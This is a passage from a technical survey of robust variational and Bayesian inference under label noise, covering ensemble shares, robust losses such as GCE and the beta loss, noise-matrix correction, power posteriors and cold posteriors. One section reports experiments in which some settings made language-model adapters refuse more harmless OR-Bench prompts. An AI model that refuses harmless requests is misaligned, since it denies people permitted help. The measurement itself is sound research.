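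A flexible network can match the noisy label frequencies without any disagreement between ensemble members. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues prove that if some parameter values reproduce the data-generating process exactly, then for α strictly between 0 and 1 the best q in the long run contains only such values. They present this as reassuring because the ensemble won't diversify needlessly. When labels are noisy, however, the data-generating process includes the errors, so with enough data every member of a flexible ensemble learns the noisy frequencies. Specialised members can persist only if the model is too rigid to represent the noise or the dataset is too small for the long-run result to apply.

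### Where the protection fails

If both members give the flipped label a probability of 0.01, their shares are equal at every α, and the label influences each as much as it would under ordinary VI. If the probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.01, the second member's share is 91% at α = 0.5 and 99% at α = 1, even though it also gives the label a very low probability. Training then pushes that member to memorise the error. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call the mechanism "relative rather than absolute". A bounded loss, by contrast, can reduce the influence of an unlikely label whatever the other members predict.

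They also compare their method with tilted empirical risk minimisation, which can give outlying examples less weight when training a single model, and they say the ensemble inherits this suppression of outliers. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because tilting across examples lowers an outlier's total weight, whereas here each example's shares across the ensemble members add up to 1. The method can therefore shift a false label from one member to another without reducing its total weight.

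The member that absorbs the label errors still counts equally in the ensemble's average prediction. In the two-member example, the clean member gives the true class a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.1. If they predict the same way on a similar test image, the average is 0.545, and the NLL is 0.61 instead of the clean member's 0.01. With seven clean members and one absorbing member, the average is 0.88. With one clean member and two absorbing members, it is 0.40 and the ensemble picks the wrong class. The damage is smaller if the absorbing member has only memorised individual training images, because its errors may not carry over to new ones. Consistent errors, such as one class often recorded as another, are more likely to carry over.

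The loss also does not guarantee that the members stay different. The KL term would discourage them from collapsing onto one another, but it is infinite for a finite set of members and a continuous prior. In their language-model experiments, Cordero-Encinar and colleagues keep only the part that draws members towards the prior, which amounts to ordinary weight decay when the prior is Gaussian. They note that diversity then depends mainly on how the members are initialised.

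The paper suggests using the shares to find suspicious examples. One divided by the sum of the squared shares gives the effective number of members that handle an example. For the flipped label, this number is 2 as α → 0, 1.2 at α = 0.5 and 1.02 at α = 1. A low number may indicate a wrong label, but a correctly labeled unusual image can also have a low number if only one member has learned that kind of image. The check misses examples that every member fits badly, because their number stays high. The paper suggests filtering out these examples or having the model abstain.

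### The language-model experiments

Cordero-Encinar and colleagues tested the method on three small language models. An ensemble of full copies would take a lot of compute, so they froze each model and trained several LoRA adapters (small sets of additional weights), each serving as one member of the ensemble.

The first experiment trained eight adapters on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and tested them on the rest. As α → 0, the adapters behaved alike. At α = 0.8, they specialised in different questions, mostly ones the original model had answered incorrectly. Specialisation was measured by each adapter's share of the total probability the ensemble gave to the correct answer. This measure shows how the adapters divided up the questions, but not whether their average was more accurate or better calibrated.

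The second experiment used preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with the better one labeled. The loss has the same form, with p as the probability an adapter gives the recorded preference. Ten adapters per model were trained and then tested on OR-Bench, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests. Each adapter answered every prompt 12 times, and another language model judged which answers were refusals. Disagreement is the variance of the refusal rate across adapters. The table compares α → 0 with α = 0.8 on harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones (Hard) and on harmful prompts (Toxic).

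| Model | Hard: refusal rate | Hard: disagreement | Toxic: refusal rate | Toxic: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.232 → 0.297 | 0.054 → 0.118 | 0.662 → 0.653 | 0.050 → 0.052 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.142 → 0.189 | 0.045 → 0.096 | 0.281 → 0.256 | 0.020 → 0.022 |
| Nemotron-3-8B | 0.446 → 0.485 | 0.060 → 0.141 | 0.678 → 0.719 | 0.047 → 0.046 |

The larger α more than doubled the adapters' disagreement on the Hard prompts in all three models but hardly changed it on the Toxic prompts. On a broader set of 80,000 mostly easy prompts, disagreement stayed the same or fell slightly. Because disagreement rose where the right response is least obvious, a system could use it to decide when to ask for clarification or pass a request to a person. The larger α also made the models refuse more of the harmless Hard prompts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

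Neither experiment tested label noise. The paper's only contaminated data are in the synthetic regression, and its appendices contain no experiment with flipped labels or poisoned examples. The preference experiment used only pairs of responses whose quality scores differed by more than one point, which removed the close calls that annotators are most likely to get wrong.

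## Losses that limit the influence of a wrong label

Because the members' shares of a false label add up to 1, reducing its total weight takes a different loss ℓ, the part of GVI aimed at a wrong likelihood. As Knoblauch and colleagues show, when D is KL and the family contains all distributions, the posterior is proportional to

π(θ) · exp(−Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)).

With log loss, exp(−ℓ) is the likelihood and the formula is Bayes' rule. With another loss, exp(−ℓ) replaces the likelihood but is not a probability. If the loss on one example can vary by at most M, a single label can change the odds between two parameter values by a factor of at most e^M, however extreme the input.

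### From divergences to losses

At a given input, let g_k be the long-run frequency with which label k is recorded, including by mistake, and let p_k be the model's probability for that label. As before, minimising the average log loss over the recorded labels, −Σ g_k log p_k, also minimises KL(g‖p), because the divergence's other term, Σ g_k log g_k, does not depend on the model.

Other divergences give other losses by the same route. The β-divergence, or density power divergence, which Ayanendranath Basu and colleagues introduced in 1998, is

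D_β(g‖p) = (1/β) Σ g_k^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β) Σ g_k p_k^β + Σ p_k^(1+β), with β > 0.

The first sum does not involve the model, and the second is again an average over recorded labels. What remains is the β loss:

ℓ_β = −(1 + 1/β) p_y^β + Σ_k p_k^(1+β).

As β → 0, the β-divergence loss becomes log loss plus a constant. At β = 1, it is, up to a constant, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and a vector with a 1 for the recorded label and 0 elsewhere.

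The γ-divergence, from Hironori Fujisawa and Shinto Eguchi in 2008, divides by the sum instead of adding it. Futami, Sato and Sugiyama (2017), in *Variational Inference based on Robust Divergences*, use it in the form

ℓ_γ = −(1 + 1/γ) p_y^γ / (Σ_k p_k^(1+γ))^(γ/(1+γ)),

which also tends to log loss, up to a constant, as γ → 0.

Generalised cross-entropy (GCE) is simpler, because it uses only the probability of the recorded label. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, define it as

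ℓ_δ = (1 − p_y^δ)/δ, with 0 < δ ≤ 1.

Generalized cross-entropy (GCE) tends to log loss as δ → 0. At δ = 1 it is 1 − p_y, half the mean absolute error (MAE) between the model's probabilities and the recorded label. Apart from a constant and a factor of 1 + β, GCE is the β loss without its last sum, and omitting that sum changes what the model learns.

### How hard one label pushes

For two classes, the table gives the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the log-odds when the recorded label has probability 0.01 and when it has probability 0.5.

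| Loss | Push at p = 0.01 | Push at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| β loss, β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| β loss, β = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| β loss, β = 1 | 0.039 | 0.50 |
| γ loss, γ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| GCE, δ = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| GCE, δ = 0.7 | 0.039 | 0.31 |
| GCE, δ = 1 (half the MAE) | 0.0099 | 0.25 |

Under log loss, the label that looks wrong has about twice as much influence as the uncertain one, but it has much less under every other loss in the table except the β loss at 0.1. A label's influence under GCE is its influence under log loss multiplied by p^δ.

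In the logistic-regression example from the start, the flipped label at x = 10 cuts the odds of the true parameter value by a factor of about 11,000 with log loss, but only 2.4 with GCE at δ = 0.7. Undoing the flip takes 25 correct labels at x = 1 with log loss and four with GCE. With GCE, undoing a flip at x = 20 also takes four.

GCE also reduces the benefit of memorising a label. Raising a label's probability from 0.01 to 1 lowers log loss by 4.6 but lowers GCE by only 1.4 at δ = 0.7. If memorising the label adds 3 to KL(q‖π), as in the earlier example, ordinary VI memorises it but GVI with this loss does not. However, GCE does not distinguish a false label from a correct one on an unusual image, and neither does a lower α in the prior term.

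### The symmetric-loss theorem

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, give a condition under which symmetric noise does not move the optimum. They call a loss symmetric if its values for the K possible labels add up to the same constant whatever the model predicts. MAE is symmetric, since Σ(2 − 2p_k) = 2K − 2, but log loss is not.

Let R be a classifier's expected loss on clean labels. With noise rate ρ, each wrong label has probability ρ/(K−1). The losses on the wrong labels add up to C minus the loss on the right one, so the expected loss on noisy labels is

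(1−ρ)R + (ρ/(K−1))(C − R) = Cρ/(K−1) + (1 − ρK/(K−1)) R.

This is a constant plus a multiple of R, and the multiple is positive when ρ < (K−1)/K, so the same classifier then minimises both. With ten classes, this holds as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong.

The identity also implies that label noise widens a GVI posterior without moving its target. At ρ = 0.2 and K = 10 the multiple is 0.78, so on average the noisy data term is the clean one with each example weighted by 0.78.

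Robustness to other kinds of noise requires stronger assumptions. For class-dependent noise, Ghosh and colleagues assume that examples of each class keep their correct label more often than they receive any particular wrong one, that no single loss exceeds C/(K−1), and that some classifier achieves zero loss on the clean labels. For noise whose rate varies with the input but which spreads errors evenly over the wrong classes, they either assume zero clean loss again or bound the clean loss of the classifier learned from noisy labels. With two classes and a highest error rate of 40%, that loss is at most five times the lowest achievable.

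The clean loss can be zero only if the classes don't overlap. In the earlier example, mislabelling 40% of class 1 cut its share of the labels at x = 1 from 73% to 44%. A flexible model trained with MAE on those labels predicts class 0 there with certainty.

#### Why MAE trains slowly

With 100 classes, an untrained network gives a correct label a probability of about 0.01. Under MAE, that label then produces the same tiny update as a label that looks false. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network with MAE for 2,000 epochs on clean CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and its test accuracy never exceeded 38.3%. Training with log loss reached 39.9% after seven epochs.

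This explains why the evidence on MAE conflicts. At 60% symmetric noise, Ghosh and colleagues found that MAE beat log loss by 98.0% to 58.9% accuracy on MNIST and by 53.3% to 30.8% on the ten-class CIFAR-10. Zhang and Sabuncu used a larger network and found the reverse on CIFAR-10 at the same noise rate, with 64.2% for MAE, 74.1% for log loss and 82.5% for GCE at δ = 0.7. They also kept the network from the epoch with the best validation accuracy, which favours log loss because a network trained with it learns the clean pattern before it memorises errors.

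GCE is not symmetric for δ below 1, but the sum of its losses over all classes stays within a limited range. Zhang and Sabuncu use this to bound how much the noise can increase the clean loss. With δ = 0.7 and ten classes, the bound is 0.04 for 20% noise and 0.28 for 60%, on a loss that runs from 0 to 1.43. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) modifies GCE to satisfy the symmetry condition exactly, which gives a family of losses that runs from the unhinged loss to MAE.

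### What a flexible model learns

The β loss, averaged over recorded labels, equals D_β(g‖p) minus a term that doesn't involve p. The divergence is zero only when p = g, so the β loss is a proper scoring rule. The γ loss is also proper, by Hölder's inequality. A fully flexible model trained with either loss therefore learns g, the distribution of the *noisy* labels, as it would with log loss.

These losses are robust only if the model is too rigid to fit the errors. Suppose a logistic regression with true θ = 1 has 990 examples at x = 1, of which 73% are class 1, and ten at x = 10, all wrongly recorded as class 0. No value of θ fits both groups. Minimizing log loss gives a compromise of θ = 0.53, while minimizing the β loss at β = 0.5 gives θ = 0.99, so the ten errors have almost no effect. A network flexible enough to fit x = 10 separately would learn class 0 there under either loss.

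Limiting the influence of a wrong label is not enough when errors occur at every input. In the earlier example with inputs of 1 and 5 and 20% symmetric noise, log loss gave θ = 0.29. The β loss at β = 0.5 gives the same value, because a fifth of the labels are wrong at each input and neither group stands out.

**GCE is not proper.** To find its optimum, minimise Σ g_k(1 − p_k^δ)/δ subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivatives equal makes g_k p_k^(δ−1) the same for every class, so

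p_k ∝ g_k^(1/(1−δ)).

At δ = 0.7 the exponent is 3.33, and the model sharpens whatever frequencies it sees.

With ten classes and 20% symmetric noise, the true label has frequency 0.8 and each wrong label has frequency 0.0222, a ratio of 36. Raising this ratio to the power 3.33 gives about 154,000. The nine wrong classes together get 9/154,000 of the true class's probability, so the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9999. If the classes do not overlap, this is almost exactly the correct probability for the clean label.

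An input can be ambiguous even when its labels are clean. For example, a blurred animal might be a dog in 70% of such pictures and a cat in 30%. The ratio 0.7/0.3 is 2.33, which becomes 16.9, so the model gives dog a probability of 0.94 when the true frequency is 0.70. Its average NLL on such inputs is 0.91, compared with 0.61 if it predicted 0.70.

Both results come from one operation, which treats any disagreement among labels as error. GCE's calibration therefore depends on why the labels disagree, which can't be determined from the recorded frequencies alone. In the logistic regression with ten flipped labels, the flips affect GCE at δ = 0.7 even less than they affect the β loss, but GCE estimates θ as 3.33 and gives class 1 a probability of 97% at x = 1 instead of 73%.

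MAE is the extreme case, since its optimum puts all the probability on the most frequent label. Ghosh and colleagues state in an appendix that the true class probabilities minimise MAE, but this holds for the distance to the *average* label, not for the average loss that training uses. Their conclusion that minimising MAE leads to the best class prediction still holds.

Raising frequencies to a power never changes their order. With unlimited data, a flexible model therefore predicts the same class under log loss, the β loss and GCE, so class-dependent noise that leads to the wrong class under one leads to it under all three. In the example where 44% of labels at x = 1 are in class 1, log loss gives the wrong class a probability of 56%, and GCE at δ = 0.7 gives it 70%. If a robust loss makes a flexible network more accurate, the gain must come from the data being finite and the network failing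 to memorise some of the label errors.

### Experiments with robust losses

Futami and colleagues used the β and γ losses in the variational objective before GVI was named. They kept KL(q‖π) and mean-field Gaussians, so in GVI's terms they changed only the loss ℓ. For classification with ReLU networks, they proved that an extreme input has unbounded influence on ordinary VI but bounded influence with either loss.

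They also estimated how flipping one training label changes the test log-likelihood, using influence functions to avoid retraining the network for each flip. On a dataset of brain-wave recordings, the average drop was 0.00165 under ordinary VI and 0.000033 with β = 0.1, a fiftyfold reduction. With tanh units in place of ReLUs, the reduction was about sevenfold.

Their accuracy tests used corrupted inputs as well as corrupted labels, so the results are less informative about label noise. The table gives test accuracy in percent with 20% outliers. The third row is ordinary VI with a fixed flip rate built into the likelihood. The last two rows are Rényi divergence to the target posterior and black-box alpha, the methods from the two preceding sections.

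| Method | Spam | Brain waves | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VI | 60.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |
| β loss | 92.2 | 56.0 | 66.2 |
| Flip rate in the likelihood | 89.8 | 60.0 | 71.4 |
| γ loss | 91.6 | 72.2 | 72.3 |
| Rényi VI | 91.6 | 57.7 | 67.6 |
| Black-box alpha | 91.6 | 67.4 | 67.1 |

Only the γ loss did well on all three datasets. The β loss brought no improvement on the brain-wave data and did worse than both alpha methods on the forest-cover data. Most differences between methods are small compared with the variation between runs. Ordinary VI had a standard deviation of 48 points on the spam data, which suggests that some runs failed outright. Much of the other methods' improvement there may come from avoiding such failures.

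*rSDNet* (Jana and Ghosh, 2026) compares many losses on the same networks, without a posterior over the weights. Its losses come from the S-divergences, a family with parameters β and λ. Setting λ = 0 gives the β loss, and setting β = 0 gives GCE with δ = −λ, up to a constant and a scale factor. This table shows accuracy on clean test labels for Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing in ten classes, after 250 epochs of training with symmetric label noise.

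| Loss | No noise | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 88.9 | 80.2 | 74.0 | 65.5 |
| β loss, β = 0.5 | 89.4 | 85.4 | 77.9 | 66.3 |
| β loss, β = 1 | 89.3 | 86.5 | 79.8 | 66.9 |
| GCE, δ = 0.7 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| β = 0.05, λ = −0.7 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 87.2 | 85.1 |

The β loss helps at 10% noise, but at 40% it is hardly better than log loss and about 19 points behind GCE. The optima of the two losses explain this gap better than their push on a label with probability 0.01, which with two classes is 0.039 both for β = 1 and for GCE at δ = 0.7. With 20% noise over ten classes, a false label has a probability of 0.022 at the optimum of the β loss with β = 1, and its push is still 0.07. At GCE's optimum its probability is about 0.000006 and its push 0.0002, so once the network has sharpened its predictions, false labels hardly push it to memorise them.

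Training can fail when δ is high. On CIFAR-10 without noise, the loss with β = 0 and λ = −0.8 (GCE at δ = 0.8) reached 19% accuracy. Raising β to 0.05 increased this to 66%. At 40% noise, the same change increased accuracy from 33% to 53%, compared with 47% for GCE at δ = 0.7.

Jana and Ghosh also prove that every loss in the family is Fisher consistent, meaning that it recovers the true class probabilities when the model is correct and the data unlimited. Their proof compares the model with the whole distribution of labels at each input, but training usually has one label per input. When λ is not 0 and β is below 1, averaging the single-label losses gives a different objective, which at β = 0 is GCE's, with the sharpened optimum. The guarantee therefore covers the β loss (λ = 0) when it is trained on single labels, but not the settings with negative λ that did best under noise.

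#### A convex version of GCE

*Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) addresses GCE's training problems. GCE is usually implemented with the softmax function, which turns a network's raw scores into probabilities and makes the loss non-convex in those scores. Bondugula and colleagues instead choose the classifier that does best against the worst label distribution consistent with the data, which gives a loss that is convex in the scores.

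At each input, the method yields the classifier's own probabilities, h, and a worst-case distribution proportional to h^(1−δ). The loss is proper for the worst-case distribution, so a flexible network fits that distribution to the noisy label frequencies, while h has the same sharpened optimum as in ordinary GCE.

Convexity reduces robustness because a non-constant convex function must grow without bound, so one false label at an extreme score can again produce an arbitrarily large loss. The experiments used symmetric noise, which does not test this weakness directly. The next table shows accuracy followed by static calibration error (SCE) at 40% noise, both as percentages. SCE is related to ECE but measures calibration across the probabilities of all classes instead of only the top one.

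| Dataset | Log loss | GCE | Minimax GCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.4 / 33.5 | 89.7 / 8.6 | 88.7 / 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.3 / 25.3 | 83.8 / 13.0 | 83.5 / 12.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.9 / 32.6 | 92.8 / 5.3 | 92.9 / 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.3 / 6.1 | 51.4 / 37.2 | 52.7 / 23.5 |

The two GCE methods are about equally accurate, and the minimax version has the lower calibration error on all four datasets. Log loss has large calibration errors on the first three, about what we would expect if the networks learned the noisy frequencies. A network that is 60% confident and 87 to 91% accurate has a gap of 27 to 31 points.

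The ranking reverses on CIFAR-100, where log loss is by far the least accurate but the best calibrated. This is plausibly because a network that is right 42% of the time should have low confidence, and training on noisy labels lowers confidence. GCE sharpens its predictions, as it does for the ambiguous animal, even though almost half of them are wrong. Log loss's lower accuracy on noisy data is a real drawback, but anyone who needs usable probabilities on a hard task with many classes can't assume that a robust loss will provide them.

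### Modelling the errors instead

A modeller can also keep log loss and correct the likelihood. Given the table (or matrix) T of class-dependent noise probabilities, the probability of recorded label j is

p(ỹ = j|x,θ) = Σᵢ T_ij p(y = i|x,θ).

Including the label noise in the likelihood is ordinary Bayesian inference with a better model, and it needs no generalised loss. In the example with 40% of class 1 mislabelled, a flexible model matches the recorded frequency of 44% by setting 0.6p = 0.44, which gives the true probability, p = 0.73. None of the losses above can make this correction, because none of them uses information about the direction of the errors.

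The correction also limits the influence of each label. With two classes and a 10% flip rate, every recorded label has a probability of at least 0.1. The flip at x = 10 then cuts the odds of the true parameter value by a factor of 5, and a label with a clean probability of 0.01 has a push of 0.073.

Everything depends on T. Zhang and Sabuncu tested log loss with the true matrix and with an estimated one, at 40% noise.

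| Dataset and noise | Log loss | GCE, δ = 0.7 | True T | Estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 81.9 | 87.1 | 85.1 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-10, class-dependent | 80.1 | 76.7 | 88.1 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 48.2 | 61.8 | 54.7 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100, class-dependent | 42.7 | 47.2 | 70.8 | 34.4 |

Correcting for class-dependent noise with the true noise matrix improves accuracy by up to 28 points over log loss. But with 100 classes the matrix has 9,900 free entries, and a poor estimate does worse than no correction. GCE is less accurate than log loss under class-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, where the errors swap similar classes and the network can become confident in the wrong label. Zhang and Sabuncu's truncated version, which leaves out any example whose label has a probability below 0.5, raises accuracy to 82.3%.

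For symmetric noise, GCE outperforms loss correction even when the correction uses the true noise matrix. Zhang and Sabuncu attribute this to memorisation. If the network can fit each training example separately, and a recorded label is most likely to come from its own class, the corrected loss, like the uncorrected one, is lowest when the network gives every recorded label a probability of 1. With 20% symmetric noise over ten classes, raising a false label's probability from 0.01 to 1 still lowers the corrected loss by 3.3, more than twice the reduction under GCE at δ = 0.7.

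A 2026 method learns the error process along with the classifier. Leeney, Handley and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Bayesian Anomaly Mitigation*, use the loss

−log[(1 − c(x)) p(y|x) + c(x) w(y|x)],

where c(x) is the probability that the label at x is corrupt and w(y|x) is the distribution of corrupt labels. Separate outputs of one network supply p, c and w. The gradient for the classifier is that of log loss times the probability that the label is clean. For a cat labelled "dog", with p = 0.01 and c = 0.2, this weight is 0.26 if corrupt labels are spread over the nine other classes. If w has learned that corrupt cats become dogs 90% of the time, it falls to 0.04.

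Leeney and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, using image features from an existing network. When 40% of the labels in four classes were changed to a similar class, the method reached 81.4% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for GCE and 78.4% for log loss. For all four classes, w identified the label that the errors produced. Symmetric noise has no such pattern to learn, and at 60% symmetric noise the method reached 83.4%, compared with 84.3% for GCE.

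The method needs no noise rate from the user, but it still has to separate errors from real ambiguity. Suppose 60% of the labels for a kind of image are "cat" and 40% are "dog". The network can fit this with p = 0.6 and no corruption, or with p = 1 and 40% corruption, all of it towards "dog". Both give the recorded labels the same probability. Leeney and colleagues rely on an automatic penalty against flagging too many labels, which arises because w must sum to 1. That penalty is part of the likelihood, so it can't favour either explanation here. In one such failure in their results, c stayed low for trucks labelled as cars, and the classifier apparently learned the wrong labels. Choosing between the two explanations requires information beyond the recorded labels, such as images whose labels an expert has checked.

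## Slowing the update: power posteriors and choosing the settings

A modeller who can't describe the label errors can still give every label less weight. A power posterior does this by raising the likelihood to a power η:

p_η(θ|D) ∝ π(θ) · Πᵢ p(yᵢ|xᵢ,θ)^η.

The power posterior is the ordinary Bayes posterior at η = 1 and stays at the prior at η = 0. In between, each label counts as a fraction η of a label. Many papers write this power as α, which gives the letter a fourth meaning. In GVI's terms, the power posterior keeps KL(q‖π) and multiplies the log loss by η. D_AR has roughly the same effect when the posterior is narrow.

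A power discounts true and false labels alike, unlike a robust loss. At η = 0.5, the flipped label at x = 10 in the first logistic-regression example cuts the odds of the true parameter value by a factor of 105 instead of 11,000. But a correct label at x = 1 raises them by a factor of only 1.21 instead of 1.46, so undoing the flip still takes 25 such labels.

### A wider posterior around the same centre

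Suppose we model the data as normal with variance 1, and the true mean is 0. Of 100 observations, 80 average 0 and 20 bad ones average 5, so the overall average is 1. With an N(0, 1) prior on the mean, the power posterior is normal with mean 100η/(1+100η) and variance 1/(1+100η).

| η | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Distance of the true value from the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
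| 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 7.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 2.0 |

Halving the power widens the posterior by 41% but moves its centre by only 0.01. To bring the true value within two standard deviations, the power must be so low that 100 observations count as five. Even then, the centre moves only because of the prior, which happens to be centred on the true value.

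*Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (Zafar and Nicholls, 2024) reports the same pattern in a model of how a word's meanings change over time. Lowering the power from 1 to 0.6 widened the posterior slightly but hardly moved it.

### Why a power below 1 can still be best

Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations*, prove that this pattern is general. As before, θ* is the parameter value with the lowest expected log loss. They assume that:

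- the number of parameters is fixed, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is unique and approximately normal around θ* in large samples;
- the log-likelihood is approximately quadratic near θ*, with curvature V per example;
- the prior is continuous and positive near θ*;
- the power posterior concentrates around θ* at the usual rate, 1/√n.

Under these assumptions, even if the model is wrong, the power posterior approaches a normal distribution centred at the maximum-likelihood estimate, with variance V⁻¹/(ηn), so the power η changes only the variance. Under slightly stronger conditions, the same holds for mean-field Gaussian approximations, whose variances come from the diagonal of V.

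The reason to lower the power is that a confident posterior around a wrong value is worse than a vague one. Avella Medina and colleagues compare the power posterior with the posterior that a correctly specified model would give. If the modeller's model is wrong with probability w, the expected divergence is

w · KL(correct model's posterior ‖ power posterior) + (1−w) · KL(ordinary posterior ‖ power posterior).

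Both terms are reverse KL divergences, which penalise a power posterior that is too narrow. They let w shrink as n grows, so that nw approaches a positive constant, and replace each posterior with its normal limit. With d parameters, true value θ₀ and b = (θ₀−θ*)ᵀV(θ₀−θ*), twice the expected divergence then becomes

d(η − 1 − log η) + η·nw·b.

The part with d is the cost of widening a posterior that was right, and the rest is the cost of being confident about the wrong value. Setting the derivative to zero gives

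η* = d / (d + nw·b),

which is below 1 whenever θ* differs from θ₀.

In the logistic regression with inputs 1 and −1, 20% symmetric noise moves the target from θ₀ = 1 to θ* = 0.57. The curvature is 0.23, so b is 0.043. With 1,000 examples, a modeller who thinks this noise has a 1% probability should use a power of 0.70, and one who thinks it has a 10% probability should use 0.19. In the second case, lowering the power from 1 to 0.19 reduces the expected divergence from 2.1 to 0.83.

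If the labels are certainly noisy, w is 1, which the theorem doesn't cover, but the same calculation gives a power of about 1/(nb) when n is large. The labels together then count as about 23 labels, however many there are, and the posterior's standard deviation stays at 0.43, the size of the bias. But the normal limit no longer applies. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) proves that the limit requires a power that falls more slowly than 1/n. For the posterior mean to behave like the maximum-likelihood estimate, the power must fall more slowly than 1/√n. At 1/(nb), the prior still affects the posterior however large n is. Here a N(0, 1) prior would pull the posterior's centre from 0.57 to about 0.48, further from the true value.

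Mean-field approximations also have a best power below 1, partly for a reason unrelated to labels, so a low best power does not measure how bad the labels are. For the posterior with correlation 0.9 from the discussion of discrepancy VI, the formula of Avella Medina and colleagues gives a best power of 0.19 even if the model is correct. That power widens each parameter's variance from 0.19 to the correct value of 1.

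The theorem compares the normal limits, not the posteriors themselves. The formula also depends on θ₀, which nobody can estimate consistently from a wrong model, and Avella Medina and colleagues offer no practical rule for setting the power.

### A Bayesian failure and the SafeBayes rule

In some models the ordinary posterior does not settle on θ* at any realistic sample size, and a lower power then improves the predictions themselves. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) give a simple example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. For each observation they toss a coin. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is normal noise around 0. On tails, both x and y are exactly 0. The model is a set of polynomials of degree up to 50, with the same noise variance at every x. The best prediction, y = 0 everywhere, is in the model and has substantial prior probability.

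In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment with 100 observations, the ordinary posterior predicted a wiggly curve. In related experiments, it moved to increasingly complex models as data accumulated. The points at (0, 0) caused the problem, even though they lie exactly on the right curve. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained only on the other points, ordinary Bayes did well.

This happens because an average of many polynomials, unlike any single one, can make narrow predictions near x = 0, where the polynomials agree, and wide ones elsewhere, where they don't. That spread matches the uneven noise and gives the average a better log loss than the best single model, so log loss favors the complexity that ruins the predicted curve.

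SafeBayes, their rule for choosing the power, removes this reward. For each candidate power, it goes through the data in order, computes the power posterior from the examples so far, and scores the next one by

E_θ[−log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,θ)].

SafeBayes then picks the power with the lowest total expected log loss, where the expectation is over a single parameter value drawn from the posterior. Scoring the averaged prediction instead tends to give a power close to 1, which doesn't solve the problem. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4 and the wiggles disappeared.

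The two scores differ only if the posterior is spread over parameter values that predict differently. With label noise, the posterior is often concentrated instead. In the logistic regression with 1,000 noisy labels, it is narrow and centred on the wrong value, so SafeBayes should leave the power near 1. SafeBayes also requires a lot of computation, since it needs a new posterior after every example for every candidate power.

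### Cold posteriors

Bayesian neural networks often predict better with a power *above* 1. Florian Wenzel and colleagues drew attention to this in 2020 and named it the cold posterior effect, after a temperature T that corresponds to a power of 1/T. A cold posterior also raises the prior to this power, but with a Gaussian prior this only changes the prior's variance. In *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022), Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues got their best accuracy on CIFAR-10 at T = 0.001, where each label counts a thousand times.

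Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, traces this to how people build benchmark datasets. Suppose S people label each image, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. The probability that all S choose class y is p(y|x,θ)^S, so the correct likelihood for the one recorded label is the usual likelihood raised to the power S. In practice this likelihood is only approximate, because the dataset omits the rejected images, which also carry information.

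Aitchison tested the idea on CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labelled each of 10,000 images. A network trained on one label per image showed a strong cold posterior effect, but the effect almost vanished when the network was trained on all 50. Aitchison acknowledges that 50 labels strengthen the likelihood much as raising it to the power of 50 would. A comparison of galaxy photographs avoids this problem. Lowering the temperature cut the test error by a factor of about three on the galaxies that volunteers agreed about most, while the change on randomly chosen galaxies was about 20%.

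Kapoor and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking how confident one label should make the model. If all probability vectors over K classes are equally likely beforehand, a label that counts η times gives its class an expected probability of

(1 + η) / (K + η).

With 100 classes this is 2% at η = 1 and 50.5% at η = 100, so an ordinary Bayesian classifier can assume far more label noise than a curated dataset contains. Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of each image, makes this worse. With K′ copies, the usual procedure gives each copy a weight of 1/K′, which weakens the likelihood if the network treats the copies as unrelated. In their experiments, simple flips worked best at T = 1, and the most varied set of alterations needed T = 0.0001 or less.

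If clean labels are the cause, corrupting them should lower the best power, though not necessarily below 1. With ten classes, the formula gives a confidence of 99% at η = 890, 80% at η = 35 and 40% at η = 5. The best power could therefore still be 5 for a dataset with 60% symmetric noise, though a real network's prior is not uniform over probabilities.

The experiments support the direction of the change. When Aitchison added noise to CIFAR-10 labels, the advantage of high powers shrank and then reversed, and powers close to 1 did better. Kapoor and colleagues also found that the best temperature depended on the noise level, on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They report the best-performing temperature at each noise level, which shows how much tuning can help but not how to tune without clean labels.

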